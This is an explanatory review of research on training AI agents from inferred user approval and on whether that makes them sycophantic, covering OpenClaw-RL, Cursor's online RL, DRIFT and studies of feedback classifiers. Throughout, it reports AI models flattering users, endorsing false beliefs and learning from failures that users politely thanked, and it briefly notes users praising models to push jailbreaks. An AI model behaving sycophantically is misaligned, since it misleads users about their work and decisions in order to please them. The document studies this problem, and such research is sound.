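# Training AI Agents on Inferred User Approval, and Whether It Makes Them Sycophantic

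## What it means to learn from a user's approval

AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some keep learning from their users after release. Software attached to the agent estimates from a user's reply or behaviour whether the user was pleased, and that estimate changes how the agent responds later. The worry is that this makes agents sycophantic, meaning that they learn to agree with, praise or validate users more than accuracy or sound judgement supports.

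Suppose a user asks such an agent to review the plan for a meal-delivery business. The plan assumes that the average customer will stay for three years, and without that assumption the business loses money. The agent can point this out, or it can call the plan ambitious and well thought through. The user then replies, perhaps with "Thanks, this is exactly what I needed" or "You've missed the point of the idea". A classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, labels the reply +1 for a pleased user, -1 for a displeased one and 0 if the reply is unclear. A training program uses that label to make the agent slightly more or less likely to give similar reviews to later users.

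The agent responds, the user reacts, and a label inferred from that reaction is used to update the agent before its next response. The update can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so affect everyone who uses that model. Or it can change only the agent's persistent memory, the notes and profiles it saves in one conversation and loads in later ones.

Both forms exist. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for personal agents that closely matches the business-plan case. A separate judge model receives each response together with the user's next message and votes +1, -1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Training runs alongside normal use, so the user never waits for it. Cursor, a commercial coding tool, has done something similar. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues,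 describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a retrained model as often as every five hours. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes the memory form. A simple formula converts the wording of the user's next message into a reward between -1 and 1, which updates a stored record of that user's preferences. A user who carries on without correcting anything counts as fairly satisfied.

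### Benefit, approval and the recorded label

Benefit is whether a response served the user's interests, judged by its accuracy or by what happened later. Approval is whether the user was pleased with the response at the time. The label is the classifier's inference about whether the user approved. A system that learns from inferred approval has direct access only to the label.

Benefit is the hardest of these to measure, but it can be measured in a narrow setting. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers who take advice from a chatbot. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores -1. A shopper who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 scores 0.8. The shopper separately rates the chatbot from 1 to 5. A shopper who needs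 8K resolution and buys a television that the chatbot falsely described as having it may rate the chatbot 5 but score -1.

Approval diverges from benefit when users cannot check the result, or cannot check it yet. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is one of the few studies to record separately the true outcome, the user's reaction and the classifier's estimate of the user's approval. Its experiments trained small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the company's database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done what they asked. When one customer wanted to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly and the classifier gave the exchange its top score. The classifier had correctly identified the customer's approval,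 but 80% of the conversations it passed on for training were failures.

The label can also be wrong about whether the user approved. In Kongsilp's simulated online shop, a user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it "so much for trying" and left. An earlier version of the classifier scored this as complete success, with 92% confidence. Three of the five agents that learned from that version collapsed after training on one to three such polite exits on the first night, and by the end they bought almost nothing. Kongsilp then rebuilt the classifier to check first whether a reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite exits and polite complaints that it mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. The rebuilt version was also the one used in the customer-service test, where the agent learned from failures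 after which customers had thanked it, because reading customers' reactions more accurately doesn't reveal failures the customers don't know about. The tests used simulated users and very small models, so these rates are a poor guide to what real users would produce, but misread reactions and mistaken approval are general problems.

People can also simply like one manner of response more than another. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of an assistant, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy above agreement less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

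In an invented example of this conflict, an agent can send people with flawed business plans either a candid review or a flattering one. The candid review benefits 80% of them and pleases 50%, while the flattering review benefits 30% and pleases 70%. The classifier makes no mistakes and records +1 for each user who is pleased and -1 for each user who isn't.

| Review | Users who benefit | Users who are pleased | Average label for approval | Average label if it recorded benefit |
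|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 |
| Flattering | 30% | 70% | +0.4 | -0.4 |

The approval labels favour the flattering review, while labels for benefit would favour the candid one. The percentages also imply a minimum number of misleading cases, even when the classifier identifies everyone's feelings correctly. Of every 100 people who receive the flattering review, at least 40 are pleased without having benefited, and of every 100 who receive the candid one, at least 30 benefit without being pleased.

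For many requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, the response the user approves of is usually the one that works. The example describes the harder case, in which the user has something invested in the answer.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when the user gives a judgement on purpose, for instance with a thumbs-up or a star rating. It is implicit when software infers the judgement from behaviour that the user did not mean as a rating, such as copying the answer, rephrasing the question, thanking the agent or leaving. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call a heart emoji on a chatbot's message implicit, although the user must press and hold the message to add it. Wang and colleagues class a remark like "that worked" as explicit.

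Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but scarce. Han and colleagues at Meta found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Implicit feedback is far more common and mostly consists of requests to try again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users refined or clarified an earlier request or commented on the response in 26.51% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. Both kinds of feedback can introduce selection bias, because they cover only some responses, and those may not be typical.

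A thumbs-up is an explicit, deliberate statement of approval, but it doesn't measure whether the response benefited the user. The author of the meal-delivery plan can sincerely give a thumbs-up to a flattering review. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other additions, contributed to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Factual and social sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is endorsing a false claim because the user believes it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 - 12 is 5 and a model that also answers 5. They count such a reply as sycophantic only if the same model answers correctly when the user has expressed no opinion, since otherwise it might simply not know the answer. In the business-plan case, factual sycophancy would be confirming that customers will stay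 for three years.

Social sycophancy is excessive praise or validation, and it often contains no claim that anyone could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it using the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A response can protect the user's face too much by affirming it or by failing to challenge the user when it should. In one example, a person left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The top human comment blamed the person, while GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". On requests for personal advice, the tested models gave emotional validation in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for human advisers. Human advisers on the internet can be too curt, so this comparison does not establish how much of the extra validation was excessive.

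Flattery of a business plan falls near the middle. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (how positively a response evaluates the position, the work or its author). Most of the excessive praise it documents overstates the quality of the user's work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that isolated this effect by keeping the work the same. AI assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Their comments became more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

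Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent agreement with false claims and praise of the user along separate internal directions, and that they could turn either behaviour up or down with little effect on the other. An agent could therefore be trained to stop confirming false assumptions about customers and still flatter every founder. Benchmarks also disagree because they measure different behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which measures whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on the benchmark from Cheng and colleagues. About 94% of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed over whether a warm tone or softened criticism counts as sycophancy.

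### Policies, reward models and human feedback

A model's policy is how likely it is to give each possible response to a prompt. For example, an agent's policy for business plans might be to send a candid review half the time and a flattering one the other half. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy to make responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

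The choice of reward determines what the model learns to do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a tool that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one -0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* - 0.25(1 - *p*), or *p* - 0.25. The tool therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Whether the code is correct affects the reward only insofar as programmers reject bad code.

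For open-ended text, developers usually need a reward model, a second model that has learned from feedback to score responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, paid annotators see several responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the common form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, training fits the scores *r* so that

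P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(*r*(*y*) - *r*(*y′*)))).

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards high-scoring responses, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An agent that learns from inferred approval can be trained the same way, with labels from its users replacing the annotators' choices, or it can skip the reward model and use each label as the reward.

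An annotator follows written guidelines and compares responses side by side, usually to a stranger's question. The guidelines can require fact-checking or tell annotators to mark flattery down. A user has no guidelines, reacts to a single response and asked the question for a reason, so the user knows things the annotator does not, such as whether the advice fits their budget or town. Criticism of a user's meal-delivery company can also hurt the user's pride, but not the annotator's. Even so, annotators somewhat favoured responses that matched the beliefs of the person asking in the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

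### Why developers want the signal

The case for learning from users is strong even if one takes the risk of sycophancy seriously. Jin and colleagues argue that annotated data grow with labelling budgets, whereas conversational data grow with actual usage. Cursor's suggestion tool alone was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that most such data go unused, although follow-up messages often reveal what was wrong with a response. Inferring approval also avoids interrupting users to ask for ratings, which is the reason Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give for studying implicit feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

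The signal also reflects each user's preferences. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred answers a beginner could follow. A single standard for all annotators would serve one of these groups badly. The signal comes from real tasks as well. The Cursor team that trained Composer, the company's coding agent, reports that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real users removes a source of error.

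There is some evidence that learning from users' approval works. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations without any ratings. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

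The result for Composer's edits is the most reassuring of these, because code that a programmer keeps is probably of some use. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, often within the hour. By contrast, the founder of the meal-delivery business replies to the review the same afternoon, long before anyone knows how many customers will stay.

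## How a user's reply becomes a training signal

After a candid review of the meal-delivery plan, the founder might write back, "How would I work out how long customers really stay?" Before an agent can learn from that message, software has to decide whether it counts for or against the review. Many systems use a language model to give each reply one of a few labels. Others train directly on the text of the reply.

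### The cues

The simplest cues are single words. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats "don't", "no" and "not" as common signs that a programmer was unhappy with the previous answer, and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. Word lists can easily misclassify replies, counting "No, that's perfect" as dissatisfaction and "thanks anyway" as satisfaction.

Developers therefore usually describe the cues in a prompt and have a language model judge the whole message. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers programmers' messages to a coding assistant, counts a user as satisfied if they express appreciation or go smoothly on to the next step, as in "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?". It counts them as unsatisfied if the assistant's last suggestion caused a new error. It labels an error message pasted without comment, or an unrelated question, "Cannot Judge".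 *TRACE* (2026), which searches agents' logs for failures, adds repeated requests, drift in what the user is asking for, and abandoned sessions as cues.

Some cues come from what users do outside the text. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used mouse tracking and webcams to record the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these signals predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. Copying is a similar cue. A user who copies a formula probably found it useful, though they might be copying it to show a colleague what went wrong.

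The sets of labels also vary. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) has one category for praise and four for negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and explains how to correct it, or asks for missing information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted more than 170,000 examples from chat logs, and Liu and colleagues adopted their categories. Kongsilp's classifier gives 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for partly wrong, 0 for wrong, or no score. Because it has no middle score, a lukewarm reaction provides no training signal.

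Training on users' replies predates current chatbots. Jin and colleagues trace the idea to a 2019 system by Hancock and colleagues, which classified users' messages, and a 2023 system by Pang and colleagues, which used the length of users' replies.

### Follow-up questions, thanks and anger

Researchers disagree about what some common replies mean. Jin and colleagues treat "Could you provide more details?" as a sign that the response fell short, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend also classify a request for missing information as negative. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from chat logs, instead counts a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because it may show that the user is engaged. The founder's question about how long customers stay could mean that the review left out something essential, or that it led the founder to examine the weakest assumption in the plan.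 In the second case, a label of -1 would penalise a useful review.

Moving on to something else is ambiguous too, because users do it when they have given up as well as when they are satisfied. It is also far more common than praise. In the WildChat logs that Jin and colleagues sorted, 40.40% of user messages were new requests. Under the judge prompt in OpenClaw-RL, a user who "moves on" counts as evidence of success, but the judge should vote 0 when an unrelated follow-up neither confirms nor denies success. How the judge separates these two cases could affect more labels than all the explicit praise in the logs.

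*WildReward* also gives positive labels to some responses that users did not comment on. It labels an ambiguous reaction as positive if the user praised the answer to a similar question within two turns. This is a reasonable guess when the user is debugging a program, but if the agent has been flattering the user, praise for one flattering answer leads to positive labels for the answers near it.

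Thanks can be mere politeness, as in Kongsilp's simulations, yet OpenClaw-RL's prompt gives "says thanks" as an example of a good outcome.

Users may be angry about the news in an answer rather than its quality. *WildReward* treats negative feedback in safety contexts as potential noise, because users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request. But refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 3% of the responses they sampled. A filter for refusals doesn't help when a founder is angry about accurate criticism and replies, "You've missed the point of the idea." That reply alone doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the point.

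Sycophancy can also make the labels wrong. *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology in the assistant's next response as strong evidence that the user had just expressed dissatisfaction. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?" out of curiosity, and a sycophantic model apologises and abandons a correct answer. The apology would count as evidence that the correct answer had displeased the user.

### How accurate the classifiers are

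Liu and colleagues labelled by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Thirty-four of the conversations came from WildChat, whose users had free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs, and 75 came from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. Two annotators agreed fairly well, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.74 with three labels (positive, negative and no feedback) and 0.60 with all six.

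GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It matched the human label for 55.4% of messages when choosing among three labels and 49.0% when choosing among six. When it only had to detect whether a message contained any feedback, it found 35.9% of the messages that did, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. An earlier prompt without examples reached only about 30% accuracy with three labels. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models probably do better.

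Interpreting replies more accurately helps only up to a point, however, because the annotators were also guessing how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a response. The researchers measured how well each classifier ranked these messages above the others by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing gets 17.8% and perfect ranking 100%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 about 26%. Many dissatisfied users apparently write nothing that reveals their dissatisfaction.

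One small model in this study scored 33.1% when given only the user's reply and 32.0% when given only the chatbot's response, so the reply was hardly more informative than the response. GPT-5.1 became less accurate when given both. In one case, the chatbot had explained how to build a search function and the user then pasted in a line of code. The model classified this change of direction as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the response as dissatisfying. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the study included so few conversations, but the finding that all of them scored low is less uncertain.

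High average accuracy can also hide the errors that do the most damage. Kongsilp's first classifier was trained on 45,514 reactions, nearly all from one dataset. When tested on other reactions from that dataset, it classified two-thirds of them, and 94% of those were correctly labeled as positive or negative. Yet it scored "I guess that'll do" as full praise, with over 90% confidence. The second version mistook about 3% of negative reactions for positive ones in testing, but 8.1% on booking and ordering tasks when its training data included no such tasks.

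Errors of this size matter because the agent trains on them repeatedly. Across 97 two-week simulations in Kongsilp's online shop, agents tended to perform worse at the end when failed attempts made up a larger share of the examples they learned from (rank correlation of -0.81). This share correlated more strongly with final performance than the number of examples did.

### How often users give feedback, and why

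Estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely, even for the same logs. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat contained feedback, as did 43 of 74 in LMSYS. Jin and colleagues, using GPT-4o on all of WildChat, put about 45% of messages after the first into categories that involve retrying or praising. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used labels from GPT-4 for 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which it marked 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. These studies count different things and select different conversations, so none of the figures is a general rate of feedback. In all of them, complaints and requests for changes outnumber praise. A training signal built from replies will therefore consist mostly of things users did not like, plus however the classifier interprets silence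 and new topics.

Liu and colleagues also examined what leads users to give feedback and found that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. This suggests that most complaints concern the quality of the answer, which supports the case for learning from them.

Praise was more troubling because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, the requests before praise were also of the lowest quality, and many were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some of these users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, where people were mostly doing their own work, the requests before praise had the highest quality. Praise can therefore be good evidence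 in one product and an attempt to manipulate the model in another.

### Learning from complaints

A developer can learn from a complaint that a response was unwelcome, and often also what the user wanted instead. Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing what the user wanted helps. For conversations in which the user had given negative feedback, they asked GPT-4o-mini to write a new answer to the original request. It saw only the request in one condition, and also the first answer and the user's complaint in another. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to reproduce the new answers, using 20,000 conversations per condition. A further condition used new answers to randomly chosen requests.

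GPT-4 graded the trained models on MTBench, 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which consists of longer requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training answers | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | -19.0 |
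| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped both models on MTBench but hurt both on WildBench, where it also hurt both with the LMSYS logs. Most of the improvement over the original models came from imitating the stronger GPT-4o-mini rather than from feedback.

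The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that the gains may carry over only to easier questions. The other is that the training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a request is vague but does harm when the user has already said exactly what they want. For example, if one user complains that a summary is too short, the model learns to answer the original request at greater length, and then gives six sentences to the next user, who asked for three. The second explanation fits the design of the benchmarks, but they did not test it separately.

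DRIFT instead treats the response that the user disliked as the rejected half of a preference pair. The model being trained generates the preferred half after it is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. After each round, the updated model generates new preferred responses. The method doesn't need examples of user approval, so it suits logs in which users rarely express satisfaction.

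Two rounds of this on about 11,000 complaints raised Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score from 48.66 to 51.69. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 37.69% to 46.64%. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers reduced that gain from about nine points to three, so most of the uncorrected gain may come from longer answers.

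The paper compares DRIFT with a version of SPIN, an existing method, that used responses that had satisfied users as the preferred half of each pair. SPIN's WildBench score fell from 48.66 to 37.86. This may be because SPIN trained a newer model to write like older ones, rather than because praise is a less useful training signal than complaints. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found that simply imitating such responses halved the AlpacaEval score of a newer model, Qwen3-4B. DRIFT may have succeeded partly by moving away from the older models' responses.

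DRIFT still creates pressure towards flattery, even though it ignores praise. If the founder complains about the candid review, DRIFT uses that review as the rejected response and takes the preferred one from a model that has just read the complaint. Neither WildBench nor AlpacaEval 2 was designed to measure sycophancy, so a softer review could go unnoticed.

### Whether automated judges miss the value of corrections

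In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that studies such as the one by Liu and colleagues had underestimated feedback because automated judges could not recognise the improvements. To test this, they created responses with known faults. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had another model make four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000. An error might swap cause and effect, or delete the condition from a database command so that it erases every user instead of only the inactive ones.

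Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the fault. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 80.8% in a breakdown by type of feedback, although the paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. In the same breakdown, less detailed feedback helped Qwen3-8B less. Its rate rose to 65.9% with a message that identified the problem without giving the solution, and to 59.5% with one that said only that the answer was wrong.

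Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions of each answer without being told about the fault. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, it preferred the version written without feedback more often, 37.8% to 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Some of those choices were reasonable because both versions could have fixed the error, so the researchers looked only at cases where the version with feedback fixed it and the other did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose the correct version in just 54.6% of these cases. It tended to favour changes of style over substance, and it did worst on errors that a similar model had failed to find on its own.

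The result on artificial errors is convincing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked samples by hand, and their judgements of whether a revision had fixed the error agreed closely with the automated ones (kappa 0.81). The result gives good reason to doubt the pairwise comparisons in which Liu and colleagues found that answers written with feedback did no better. It addresses Liu and colleagues' training results less fully, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models.

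They also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The feedback raised the rate of successful revisions from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are weak evidence because human and automated judgements agreed much less on this data (kappa 0.24).

For sycophancy, the larger problem is how the study defined success. In the artificial set, the simulated user was always right, because the model that wrote the feedback had also inserted the error. In real conversations, a revision succeeded if it addressed what the user had said, so a model that gave in to a mistaken objection would have passed. The researchers removed feedback that reflected only personal taste, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and they removed all praise. The study therefore shows that corrections can contain information a model lacks, but it does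 not show what a model learns from approval.

### OpenClaw-RL, step by step

OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues' system for personal agents, uses both bare reactions and written corrections. Its judge reads users' messages and the output of software tools, and its majority vote becomes the reward. The judge is instructed to vote +1 if the task seems to have progressed, 0 if the evidence is unclear, and -1 whenever the user asks for a repeat, a correction or any modification.

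Taking a majority reduces random errors in the votes, but not errors that every vote shares. If the prompt lists thanks as a good sign, three votes will probably all be +1 even when the user said thanks only to end the conversation politely.

Using a separate prompt, the judge decides whether the next message contains information that would have improved the response. If it does, as in "You should have checked the file first" but not "thanks, looks good", the judge condenses the message into a hint of one to three sentences. The system then adds the hint to the original request and recalculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its actual response.

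Suppose the agent began a sentence about the file's contents with a word that had a 20% probability, and that the probability falls to 5% when the hint is included. The natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.05/0.20), is about -1.39. In its personal-agent experiments, the system limits these values to between -1 and 1 so that a single token can't dominate the update, so it would use -1 here. Training then makes that word less likely in similar situations, even without a hint. This example is simplified, because the method actually compares probabilities for the four most likely tokens at each position. It also generates three hints per response and keeps the one that changes the most likely tokens least, because hints that implied a very different response made training unstable.

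The votes and the hints feed one training objective:

total loss = *w*₁ × (loss from the votes) + *w*₂ × (loss from the hints),

with both weights set to 1. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. The vote applies equally to the whole response, while the hint distinguishes between its parts. When a reply contains no correction, only the vote contributes.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users, all played by the model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework help without signs of AI writing such as bold text, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent succeeded once its first response satisfied the user's preference in three consecutive sessions. When one model served all three users, success took an average of 10.3 sessions with votes and hints together, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems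 that stored preferences in memory needed 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the advantage over memory disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1).

These numbers measure how quickly an agent learns what its users like, not whether its comments on the homework were accurate. The test for the teacher's preference looked for warm phrases such as "well done!", and the simulated teacher was told that it knew nothing about the homework and could only make general requests, such as asking for gentler comments. Before training, one comment on a student's work read "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it ran to several paragraphs, with emoji, "Brilliant work!" and the remark that many students miss a step this one had got right. The student's answer was correct and the teacher had asked for warmth, so this is not clearly sycophancy. But the agent learned to praise from a user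 who could not tell whether the praise was deserved, and the reported results don't show how it then treated wrong answers.

### Training on the conversation itself

Jin and colleagues turn replies into pairs of responses. When a user asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier response, and training favours the rewrite over the original. A second method, which needs no follow-up, summarises the user's past conversations as a short description of their preferences. It then generates 64 responses to a request, and a reward model, given the description, picks the best and the worst.

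Ten human evaluators preferred the two trained models' responses to those of the original, Llama-3.1-8B, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. The users' replies contributed only part of this improvement. In automated tests based on WildChat users, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points when a reward model first removed low-quality examples, and 2.5 points when it did not. The researchers attribute the difference to harmful, inconsistent or eccentric feedback in the raw logs. They also trained a model on new answers written without using the users' replies. It scored 46.3% on the WildChat tests, against 52.0% for the rewriting method, and came within one point of that method on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. Liu and colleagues found something similar, but automated judges produced both results and may have missed some genuine corrections.

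The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues has no classifier, rewrite or reward model. It places the user's next message in the prompt, marked as a message from the future, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original response. For a token *y*ᵢ, a request *x* and a follow-up *o*, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = log [ P(*y*ᵢ given *x*, *o* and the earlier tokens) / P(*y*ᵢ given *x* and the earlier tokens) ].

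For example, a user might ask for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and complain when the model replies with a full sentence. The words after "yes" become less likely when the model can also see the complaint, so they get a negative signal and training discourages them. OpenClaw-RL's hints work on the same principle, except that a judge first extracts the correction. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing, although such messages occasionally had a weakly positive effect. The method therefore doesn't have to decide what a change of subject means.

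User approval still shapes training when there is no classifier. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the replying user's reward, meaning whatever that user wants. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. If the founder objects to the candid review, a model given the objection would probably write a kinder one, so training would make the critical sentences less likely even though nobody had labelled the founder's reply. The researchers acknowledge that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading responses. They suggest adding principles to the prompt about how to interpret feedback, but did not test this.

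### Corrections that can be checked

The best results come from replies that someone could verify. In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, simulated users pointed out where a solution to a maths problem had gone wrong, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the answer. Training the model on its revised solutions raised its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The error locations came from human annotations, so the complaints were true.

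Tool outputs have a similar advantage, because whether a program crashes does not depend on anyone's feelings. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent to solve problems with software tools, adding the judge's step-by-step votes to a reward for correct final answers raised its score from 0.19 to 0.25. The votes supplemented a test of correctness in that experiment, whereas they were the main evidence of success in the experiment with the teacher.

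A correction is only useful in this way if someone checks it. The founder might reply, "Assume customers stay for three years, that's normal in this industry." OpenClaw-RL's judge could easily turn this message into a hint because it specifies exactly how to change the review. The prompt for writing hints from users' messages calls for something concrete that would improve the response, but it includes no instruction to check whether the user is right. A developer could compare the founder's claim with industry figures before training on it, but couldn't do the same with "Thanks, this is exactly what I needed," which makes no claim about the business.

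## Whether people approve of agreement more than accuracy

Training on approval makes an agent more flattering only if users approve of flattering responses more than candid ones. The invented business plan example assumed that they do. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that people comparing supportive responses with critical ones approve more of the supportive ones. There is much less evidence that approval keeps rising as flattery increases.

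### Early evidence from annotators

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the beliefs of the person asking. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the annotators' choices. They used the same formula as for reward models, but with the difference between the two scores written as a weighted sum of the features:

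*r*(A) - *r*(B) = *α*₁*φ*₁ + ... + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃.

Each *φ* is +1 if response A has more of the feature, -1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability that annotators preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, so a response that led on only one feature would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Annotators also favoured truthful responses. The formula measures each feature with the others held equal, so it doesn't directly show which response annotators prefer when one is agreeable and the other is true. If each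 advantage were worth six points, annotators would split evenly.

A second experiment tested agreement against accuracy directly. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, from the easily refuted (sound can travel through a vacuum) to the more plausible (you should wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing). For each one, they wrote a bare correction and generated two longer responses, a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that agreed with the mistake. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, five for each pair, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

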